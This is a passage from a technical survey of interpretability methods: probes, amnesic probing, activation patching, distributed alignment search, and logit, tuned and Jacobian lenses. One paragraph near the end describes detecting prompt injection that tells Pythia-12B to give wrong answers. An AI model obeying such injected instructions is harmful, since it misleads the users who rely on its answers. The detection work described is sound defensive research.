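A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property of interest. The probes for harmful prompts, for example, mostly picked up phrasing. Neither control tasks nor code length would necessarily have exposed this, because phrasing is a real regularity and easy to detect. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether high probing accuracy means that a property matters for the model's task, and later work cites them as showing that it does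 not.

Researchers usually address this by building test data in which the two properties vary independently, as Wang and colleagues did with harmless requests written in the form of harmful ones. This works for the correlates researchers think of, but they cannot list them all.

Even when the label is right, high accuracy does not show which part of the activations matters. Tiwari and colleagues trained several logistic-regression probes on the same truth labels, varying only how strongly training penalised large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the most heavily penalised probe and the unpenalised one shared only about 4 of their 30 most important features. The features that seemed to matter therefore depended on a setting that barely affected accuracy.

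*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar problem in Qwen3-8B. Patching the direction with the highest decoding accuracy recovered at most 0.02 of the change in output. Patching along the mean difference between paired activations had nearly the same effect as patching the whole activation. Some random directions also decoded well above chance, so decoding was easy.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) suggests a partial fix for linear probes that predict a number. Unpenalised probes decoded the target well but failed when tested by intervening along their directions. Probes with a penalty on large weights mostly passed this test if the strength of the penalty was chosen by the effect of the intervention. The fix therefore requires an intervention and no longer relies on accuracy alone.

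### When probes and behaviour disagree

If probes measured the grammatical knowledge a model relies on, models with better probe scores should do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 openly available models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model, including Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

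The structural probe's accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores between models, which was not statistically significant, and a probe for the word that each word depends on explained none. Among 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement (matching "herself" to "Mary", for instance) showed a significant relation between probe accuracy and BLiMP score. Even that result is doubtful, because a control probe for non-grammatical similarity between words significantly predicted scores on irregular forms.

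With only 32 models, such a regression could miss a moderate relation, so a sentence-by-sentence comparison by Agarwal and colleagues is more informative. In difficult test sets, they checked whether the model preferred the right sentence and whether the probe found the grammatical link that seemed most relevant to that choice, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes disagreed in roughly 40% to 60% of cases for most models, about as often as two coin flips would. A probe's success on a sentence therefore poorly predicts the model's success on it. The team did not intervene on the activations, so the models may still use the trees in some way.

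The opposite failure occurs when a probe finds the right answer but the model does not give it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters to judge 1,200 logical conclusions. Half were valid, and half had been made invalid by a single change. The model answered "yes" to all of them, but linear probes on its activations scored 0.96. The probes also worked on logical structures they had not been trained on, and scored 0.90 when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one.

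Villuri and colleagues traced the model's errors mostly to a badly placed threshold, rather than to a failure to use answers it had internally. Suppose the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by 3 on valid conclusions and by 2 on invalid ones. The model then always answers "yes", although its scores separate the two groups perfectly. Across 90 combinations of models and answer labels, the threshold's offset closely predicted accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). However, an 8-billion-parameter model did worse than a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family because of a different problem in how it gave its answer.

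*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found much the same in the larger Qwen3.5-9B. On short chains of reasoning, a probe separated right from wrong with an AUROC of up to 1.00, while the model answered "yes" almost every time. On questions about whether one thing is in front of or behind another, the default push towards "yes" measured 1.58, while the signal from the particular question measured only 0.63. In both cases, the information affected the scores, but not enough to change the answer.

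*Decodability is Not Causality*, by Tiwari and colleagues, is less damaging to probes than its title suggests. Removing the probe's entire direction from Gemma-2-9B's activations changed 18.1% of the True/False answers, so the direction did matter. The probe's weights alone were a poor guide to the features behind the answers, but combining them with how strongly each feature was active worked better. Ablating the top 16 features on this combined ranking changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features best aligned with the probe.

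Those changes did not make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, ablating the features that mattered to both probe and model turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results come mainly from one model and one layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap varies between models. The paper decoded concepts' categories in all four models it studied, but the directions it found gave much less control over the output in Qwen3 14B than in two Llama models.

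### What a low probe score shows

A low score shows that one kind of probe, trained on particular labels and examples, could not recover the property at the layer and position tested. The property may be easy to read at another layer, or the labels may not match how the model encodes it, as with the black and white labels in Othello. If Pimentel and colleagues are right, a low score can hardly ever show that the information is absent, and at best shows that it is hard to extract.

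A negative result means more if the same probe succeeds on a comparable property. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model could choose competently between two actions, but a probe for the continuation it had not chosen did no better than the baselines. The probe's design made it insensitive to the labels it had to distinguish, so it would have failed whether or not the model represented the alternative. An improved probe could read the continuation the model chose, but found no additional signal for the other one. This is better evidence that the model did not represent the alternative, though the paper calls the result exploratory and limits it to the type of probe used.

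Activations can also affect the output in ways that a probe misses. Researchers derive a function vector from a model's activations on examples of a task, such as translating words, and add it to the activations in another run to make the model perform that task. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, function vectors steered the output even though a two-layer probe and two kinds of lens all failed to decode the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* suggests this happens because function vectors encode instructions for computing an answer, not the answer itself. If so, a probe trained to decode the answer would be testing for the wrong information.

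## Testing whether the model uses what was found

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers change the activations that carry it and observe how the output changes. They can remove the property and see whether the model gets worse at its task, or replace the property's value with the one from another run and see whether the output changes to match. Both tests can miss a property that the model uses, and both can produce effects that never occur in a normal run.

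### Removing a property

To make a linear probe with the weights w useless, researchers subtract the part of the activation h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h · w / |w|²) w

Afterwards the weighted sum w · h′ is zero for every text, so the probe always gives the same answer. The components of the vector at right angles to w do not change.

Suppose h = (3, 3, 4), where the first number is 3 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −3 when it is singular. A probe with the weights w = (1, 0, 0) reads this number. Since h · w = 3 and |w|² = 1, removal gives (0, 3, 4). If the second number is a copy of the first, and the model uses the copy to choose between "is" and "are", its choice stays the same. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model does not use information about whether the subject is plural.

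The usual remedy is to repeat the removal. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes that probe's direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. In the example, the next probe would find the direction (0, 1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 0, 4), and the model can no longer choose the right verb.

Repeating the removal carries the opposite risk of removing too much. Suppose the third number encodes the topic, and plural subjects are more common in sports reports. A third probe can then use the topic to identify plural subjects better than chance, so INLP removes the topic too, leaving (0, 0, 0). If the model now predicts words badly, the cause may be the loss of the topic.

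In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on. They removed one property at a time from the final layer of BERT-base, which has 768 numbers per token, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In their main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

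| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
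| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing information about them did not hurt word prediction. BERT seems not to use this information at this point, although it may have used it in earlier layers. Removing basic part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 points for removing random directions. This is good evidence that the final step of word prediction depends on part of speech or on something closely tied to it.

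The result for dependencies is much weaker than the drop to 7% suggests. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy nearly as much. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, accuracy was 4.7% whether they removed dependencies or random directions. The experiment therefore gives little support to Elazar and colleagues' claim that dependencies matter for word prediction.

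They also checked whether the removal had destroyed other information by giving the model the correct label as an extra input and retraining the layer that predicts the word. Accuracy recovered to 97% for the basic part of speech but only to 74% for dependencies, so removing dependencies had destroyed other information too. These figures slightly overstate the recovery, because retraining with the extra input raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed.

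BERT's errors support the result for parts of speech. When the word was hidden, removing part-of-speech information cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some examples, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". A model that had lost track of which kind of word belongs in the gap would make such mistakes.

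INLP removes many directions, but this is a weakness of INLP more than of amnesic probing itself. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that mean projection and LEACE remove the information in a more targeted way than INLP does.

### Exchanging a property between runs

Removal can leave an activation that no sentence would produce, such as a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Activation patching avoids part of this problem by using a value from a real run. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a collection of sentence pairs for this purpose. One pair is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". To test a direction v of length 1:

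1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations at one layer and position. Call them h_base (singular) and h_source (plural).
2. Measure how far each lies along v, as v · h_base and v · h_source.
3. Run the singular sentence again, replacing its activation with h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v.
4. Check whether the model's preference moves from "is" towards "are".

A shift towards "are" is more specific evidence than a drop in accuracy, which almost any damage can cause. But patching, like removal, can miss copies of a property. If the singular sentence gives (−3, −3, 4) and the plural one gives (3, 3, 4), patching along (1, 0, 0) produces (3, −3, 4). The model uses the second number, so it still answers "is". Copying all three numbers would make it answer "are", which shows that the property matters somewhere in this activation and that the chosen direction missed it.

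### Checking that the edit worked

A failed edit and an unused property can look the same from outside. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, therefore checked the edited activations themselves. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the right verb is "locks" because "boy" is singular. A good edit would change the subject from singular to plural and leave the information about "keys" alone. To see whether it had, they trained separate validation probes on sentences that the editing methods had not used, and scored each edit in three ways:

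- Completeness, C, is 1 when the validation probe for the subject gives exactly the intended result. After an exchange, that means certainty about the new value. After a removal, it means even odds between singular and plural.
- Selectivity, S, is 1 when the validation probe for the other noun gives the same result as before. (Hewitt and Liang's measure of how much a probe memorises has the same name but is unrelated.)
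- Reliability is 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but scores badly on completeness, and so on reliability.

Every method became more complete but less selective as the researchers made its edits stronger. INLP's reliability in the final layer, even at its best setting, ranged from 0.11 on GPT-2 to 0.84 on Pythia-1.4B. It was 0.46 on BERT, the model used in the amnesic experiments. A linear method that pushes activations over to the other class scored 0.84 on BERT but only 0.43 on GPT-2.

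Nonlinear methods did best in almost every case. They train a small neural network as a probe, then adjust the activation slightly until the probe's prediction changes. The simplest scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, but only 0.55 on BERT. Canby and colleagues conclude that linear edits may give an inaccurate picture of what models use, especially in the middle layers.

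This evaluation is circular in that another probe judges whether the edit worked. The nonlinear methods come from research on adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that fool a classifier. Changes that fool one classifier often fool another, so a high score might partly reflect weaknesses that the two probes share. However, more complete edits also disrupted the models' choice of verb more, which fooling the probes alone would not explain. The experiment covers one easy task with two properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a small Pythia model, and reports perfect completeness for a newer method.

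### Directions trained to have an effect

The directions so far came from probes, which learn to predict a label. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a direction from the model's output. It patches along a candidate direction, measures the probability of the desired answer, adjusts the direction to raise that probability, and repeats this over many sentence pairs.

On the 29 grammatical tasks in CausalGym, DAS moved the output far more than any other method. In Pythia-1b, its average effect was 10.7 on a log-odds scale, compared with 3.7 for the directions of linear probes. But Arora and colleagues also confirmed that DAS can make a model produce arbitrary outputs unrelated to the sentence's grammar. When they adjusted the scores for this ability, DAS fell to 3.3 and the probes rose to 4.2. The probes scored higher than DAS in six of the nine models, including all of the larger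 ones. The adjustment follows the same logic as control tasks for probes, except that here the method learns to control the output.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how a learned direction can have more effect than the whole activation that contains it. Suppose the model's preference for "are" is 2a − b, and a is 3 higher and b is 4 higher in the plural sentence than in the singular one. Copying both numbers from the plural sentence to the singular one raises the preference by 6 − 4 = 2. Copying only a raises it by 6, because b no longer offsets part of the increase. In normal runs a and b change together, so the model never produces that effect of 6.

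Distributed alignment search (DAS), when trained to make the desired answer as probable as possible, tends to find directions that move the model's answer further than replacing the input does. When Tanyel and Ayvaz applied it to movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction in the last activation before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. They then changed only the training objective, rewarding DAS for matching the effect of replacing the input instead of exceeding it, and most of the excess disappeared. DAS also found effects earlier in the network, at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

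Copying the whole activation requires no training, so it is an easy baseline. If a learned direction has a larger effect than this baseline, the difference is not extra evidence that the direction carries the property.

### Dormant pathways

A patch can even succeed through a part of the model that normally has no effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a toy network that takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output is always x, which comes from the third number. The first number is never used. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

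Suppose we now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two numbers. The activation starts as (1, 0, 1). The runs differ along this direction only because their first numbers differ, but the patch spreads that difference over both numbers and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in a normal run with x = 5, even though the third number, which carries x to the output in a normal run, is still 1.

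Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave some milk to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads detect which name is repeated and pass its position to later heads, which copy the other name. It had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to look for a direction in that MLP that carries the repeated name's position, and for another in the residual stream after the layer. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

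| What the patch copies | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The disconnected part of an activation is the part that has no effect on the next step. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neurons' activations have no effect on anything downstream. The learned MLP direction depended heavily on those dimensions, whereas copying the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, although its effect was also somewhat larger than that of copying everything. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect in an MLP whose weights they had replaced with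 random numbers, so a successful patch at such a location can hardly show what the model learned.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. Several of them had developed DAS, and they regard such cases as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They point out that the test can also reject good directions. When they remove the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1), the direction everyone accepts as the real path in the toy network, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

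That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5 again. The test still fails in the toy network, though, because the illusory direction gives the same result when rescaled the same way. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial there, since rotating the three numbers swaps the two directions. The argument has to rely on real models, where an MLP and the residual stream are separate components.

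In GPT-2, the MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components contribute to the prediction, so a single one that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the predicted name. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only force one particular answer.

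Whichever side's wording is used, patching the whole MLP showed that in normal runs this layer's output did not push GPT-2 towards the name that the learned direction favoured. The 47% is therefore misleading as evidence of whether the model uses this MLP to pass on the name's position.

### When the model makes up for the loss

An ablation can also have too little effect because later components compensate for the loss, a behaviour known as self-repair (McGrath et al., 2023, cited in Makelov et al.). Some components that are normally inactive on a task become active when an earlier component is ablated, so the output changes less than the earlier component's normal role would suggest. GPT-2 has such backup heads for the task with Mary and John. A small effect therefore shows only that the model can do the task without the component, which it may still use in every normal run.

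Later layers can also recover information that was removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed the basic part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. When they removed it in the upper half of the network, the probes lost between 17 and 46 points. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, so the later layers could presumably work out the part of speech again from what was left, such as the identity of the word. If behaviour survives a removal in an early layer, researchers should probe the later layers before concluding that the model doesn't need the property.

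### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Researchers also patch activations to test a hypothesis about a whole algorithm, which is called causal abstraction. For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm might be to work out whether the repeated name came first or second, and then output the other name. They map the intermediate variable, "first or second", onto some part of the activations. They then patch that part between many pairs of sentences and count how often the output matches what the algorithm would give if its variable changed in the same way. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Wu and colleagues hold that an algorithm with 100% accuracy faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the interventions tested.

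That reading depends on how freely researchers may choose the mapping. DAS permits only linear mappings, which rotate the activation and pick out some of the resulting numbers, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output has some activation that leads to it.

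The two assumptions suggest why the result holds. If the activation identifies the input, as in Pimentel and colleagues' argument about probes, a sufficiently flexible mapping can compute the variable on its own. After the exchange, it can produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve its input and give the required output when supplied with the right activation.

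This also happens in practice. With nonlinear mappings, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the Mary and John task in randomly initialised language models, which have learned nothing. They also got near-perfect fits for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot solve the task. More encouragingly, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect fit as training went on. The complexity of the mapping therefore seems to be informative about the network even where the accuracy is not, much as code length can distinguish two equally accurate probes.

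It is hard to decide how complex a mapping to allow. A linear mapping cannot find information that the model encodes nonlinearly, and Canby and colleagues' results suggest that linear edits are often inadequate. An unrestricted mapping can find any algorithm in any model. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity between these extremes. Researchers can at least fit the same kind of mapping to a randomly initialised copy of the model. If it fits the copy equally well, the score is not evidence that the trained model runs the algorithm.

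## Reading intermediate layers as words: the logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens turns any activation into a ranked list of tokens. Researchers don't have to decide first which property to look for, as they do when they train a probe or patch an activation, so the list may contain things nobody thought to test for. It is also easy to read too much into the list, because a column of sensible words looks like a transcript of the model's reasoning.

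### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the simplest lens in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. A transformer normally applies its final normalisation (a rescaling of the numbers in h) and the unembedding matrix W_U only once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same two steps after an earlier layer ℓ:

scores at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

A "logit" is a token's score before the softmax. The final state is h_ℓ plus whatever the later layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it shows what the model would output if it stopped at layer ℓ. It requires no training and works at any layer and position.

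nostalgebraist tried it on the 48-layer GPT-2 as the model read the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Then came shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, though some positions skipped a phase. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was at first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" it was "million" and then a comma, although the abstract continues with "billion". By the middle layers, the token that GPT-2 would eventually choose was usually already among the leading candidates.

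The post tentatively suggests that GPT-2 turns its input into a prediction almost at once and spends the remaining layers refining it. One of its examples complicates this. The text contained the phrase "when people say" twice, followed the first time by "plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word ranked low in the lens until the very last layers. The word kept an unusually high rank at the position of the first "plasma", so the information probably stayed there until an attention head copied it to the later position, much as heads do in the two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues. The lens reads one position at a time, so a token missing from its list may be available at another position.

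Later studies have used the lens to look for intermediate steps that differ from the output. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) tracks the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English counterpart through the layers of Llama models, and the English word appears as an intermediate step. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the lens on character-counting questions to find where a model suppresses the correct answer.

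As with a probe, such a reading does not show that later layers use the token. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that they may overwrite the top token and may rely on information that never ranks high. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) takes a high score to mean only that the activation is aligned with the token's row in the model's output table, W_U. This narrow interpretation is the safest, because the model can still output a different word.

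### When earlier layers use a different format

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) ran the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B with an excerpt from the paper that introduced the transformer. The lens gave no interpretable prediction before layer 21, even in a modified version that kept the model's last layer in place. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. Depending on the model and layer, the lens's top tokens may include a guess about the next word, a copy of the current one, or noise.

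This can happen in a model with two numbers in its residual stream and two words in its vocabulary. The row of W_U for "cat" is (1, 0) and the row for "dog" is (0, 1). At a middle layer, the state is h = (1, 0), so the lens gives "cat" a score of 1 and "dog" a score of 0. The remaining layers then rotate the state by 90 degrees to (0, 1), which here means adding (−1, 1), so the model outputs "dog" even though the lens returned "cat".

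The rotation loses no information, but the middle layer stores "dog" in a different format from the one W_U reads. nostalgebraist had already pointed out that a model could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute the same thing, which would make the lens fail. This is less likely in transformers because each layer adds to h instead of replacing it, so keeping the same format is easy to learn. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and GPT-Neo is an exception.

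The lens can also fail without any rotation. Suppose the later layers add (0, 2) for every text. The state (1, 0) then ends up as (1, 2), and the model again outputs "dog" where the lens returns "cat". The lens fails here because it treats the later additions as zero, which leaves out this constant.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for both problems by training a small translation step for each layer:

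tuned lens(h_ℓ) = logit lens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

A_ℓ is a square matrix that can rotate and stretch the activation, and b_ℓ is a list of constants. Together they define an affine map. In the first toy case, A can learn the 90-degree rotation that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the lens returns "dog". In the second, b = (0, 2) is enough. The model, including W_U, stays frozen.

Training adjusts A and b so that the lens's probabilities q come as close as possible to the model's final probabilities p. The measure of distance is the KL divergence:

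KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token) · log₂ [p(token) / q(token)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the model's final probabilities are 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", while the lens gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. Each translation step starts as the identity, which leaves h unchanged, so training begins from the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of translation steps in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

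The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next word. Belrose and colleagues argue that this training therefore doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned, whereas training a probe on outside labels can. This holds for the model as a whole, but a lens at layer 10 can still learn to predict what the model computes only at layer 30.

### Bias, causal tests and early uses

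The logit lens is biased if, on average across texts, it gives some tokens more probability than the model's output does. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's output, and taking the KL divergence between the two averaged distributions. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The same measure gave only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models of very different size.

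Such a bias makes changes between layers hard to interpret. If the lens overrates "cat" at layer 10 for every text, a drop in the probability of "cat" by layer 20 may not mean that the model's prediction for this text has changed. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and its predictions were closer to the final output. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B also worked well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model finetuned from LLaMA-13B.

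Belrose and colleagues then tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same parts of the activation as the model. They searched for the directions along which replacing the activation's value with its average most changed the lens's output. They then made the same replacements inside the model to see how much its own output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a strong effect on the lens and a weak one on the model.

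The researchers also tested whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. At each layer of Pythia-160M, they replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text. The resulting changes in the two outputs matched better at later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These interventions support the tuned lens more strongly than a good match with the output would, because they show that it reads parts of the activation that affect what the model does. The model may still not have computed the lens's top-ranked word at that layer. Suppose one direction encodes only that a question asks for a colour. The model needs this information to answer, and the lens can use it to rank "red" first. Replacing the value along that direction would disrupt both the model's answer and the lens's prediction, even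 though the model had not yet computed which colour was right.

The first applications used the tuned lens mostly to follow predictions through the layers. One extended earlier work on prompts containing worked examples with wrong answers. It covered BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens had been too unreliable. On one task with these prompts, accuracy peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer.

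Belrose and colleagues also tested whether a lens could help detect prompt injection, where text in the input tells a model to disregard its instructions. They gave Pythia-12B nine question-answering tasks, with and without an added instruction to give a wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each possible answer at every layer and trained anomaly detectors on the normal prompts alone. On five tasks, the detectors were perfect or nearly perfect, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00. However, a simpler detector, which measured how far a middle-layer activation lay from those of normal prompts, scored 1.00 on all five. On the other four tasks, it did better on two and clearly worse on only one. The injected prompts were therefore easy to detect, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer a lens for the task.

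The tuned lens improved more clearly on the logit lens as a measure of how difficult a question is for the model. Belrose and colleagues counted how many layers Pythia-12B needed before its top answer stopped changing, and compared this with how late in training the model had settled on its answer to the same question. With the tuned lens, the two were positively correlated on all 11 tasks reported, with coefficients from 0.16 to 0.66. The correlation was higher than with the logit lens on eight of the tasks. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

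### Forecasting an output and reading a computation

The tuned lens is trained only to match the model's final output, so it can use anything in the activation that correlates with that output. Suppose the activation at layer 10 shows only that the answer will be a colour, and in the training texts the model eventually answers "red" in 60% of such cases and "blue" in 40%. A lens that minimises average KL divergence will give "red" a probability of 0.6 in every such case.

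Layer 10 held only the category. A researcher may wrongly conclude that it already held the answer if the model later computes "red", or that the model changed its answer if it later computes "blue". The lens's list of tokens is a good forecast of the output given the information available at that layer, but it doesn't show whether the model has already computed the answer.

The tuned lens can obscure intermediate steps in a large model too. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. To answer one prompt with "red", the model first had to identify the planet Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments such as "vah" before layer 58, then showed "Mars" and later "red". On a mental-arithmetic prompt, the logit lens likewise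 showed the intermediate value "nine" before the answer "seven". "Mars" and "nine" did appear further down the tuned lens's lists at some layers, but predictions of the output ranked above them.

The same paper tested this on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The tuned lens was the best method at predicting the output at every depth, but the worst at recovering the intermediate concepts. It recovered almost none in the sets on word associations and poetry, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. The comparison may favour the Jacobian lens, which the same paper introduced, but the tuned lens also did worse than the logit lens, which is older and needs no training.

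In their survey, Barez and colleagues accept the criticism, largely because of this evidence. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, claims that the logit lens can find intermediate variables, though less well than the Jacobian lens.

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage depended even less on the prompt. The matrix A left activations almost unchanged there, and the better predictions came from the constants b alone. Because b is the same for every text, it can make common words more probable but reveals nothing about a particular prompt. A lens with only b would therefore be a useful baseline for any reading from early layers.

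In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained linear maps to predict several tokens ahead from a single activation in GPT-J. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the model outputs "New" and then "York". They tested the maps at positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. At the best layer, the map matched the model's next token in 98% of cases and the one after that in 29%.

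The model computes the final-layer state it uses to predict "York" only after "New" has joined the text, so the map cannot recover that state from the earlier position. It can still predict "York" correctly because "York" often follows "New", but such pairings don't fully explain these predictions. A stronger method, which inserted the activation into a run with a specially trained prompt, reached 48% accuracy, more than twice that of a baseline that used only the frequencies of adjacent token pairs. The activation therefore held more information about the coming text than those frequencies could supply, but this does not establish that the model had already chosen the later word.

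Readers of tuned-lens results don't always consider that the lens may be forecasting the model's later output rather than decoding what a layer already represents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes these results as evidence that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that a trained lens had a decoding accuracy of 0.30 to 0.36 in the middle layers, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the logit lens. When used to trace how a model completes a pattern, the trained lens showed the first sign of the process six layers earlier. The paper attributes the difference to rotated activations, which is plausible, but forecasting could also make the sign appear earlier.

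The choice of lens does not always matter. In an exploratory check on 100 prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses and found no significant change in its results. When the two lenses disagree about when an answer appears, it can help to block attention between positions, as Geva and colleagues did for factual prompts. If "red" has reached the last position by layer 38, blocking that position's attention to earlier positions from then on should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer changes, it still depended on information from the earlier positions, and "red" at layer 38 was at least partly a prediction of what later layers would produce.

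## The Jacobian lens: reading activations by their average effect on later output

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures which outputs an activation helps to cause, whereas the tuned lens learns which outputs tend to follow an activation. The Jacobian lens ranks tokens by how the final layer responds to small changes in earlier layers.

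### From small changes to a list of words

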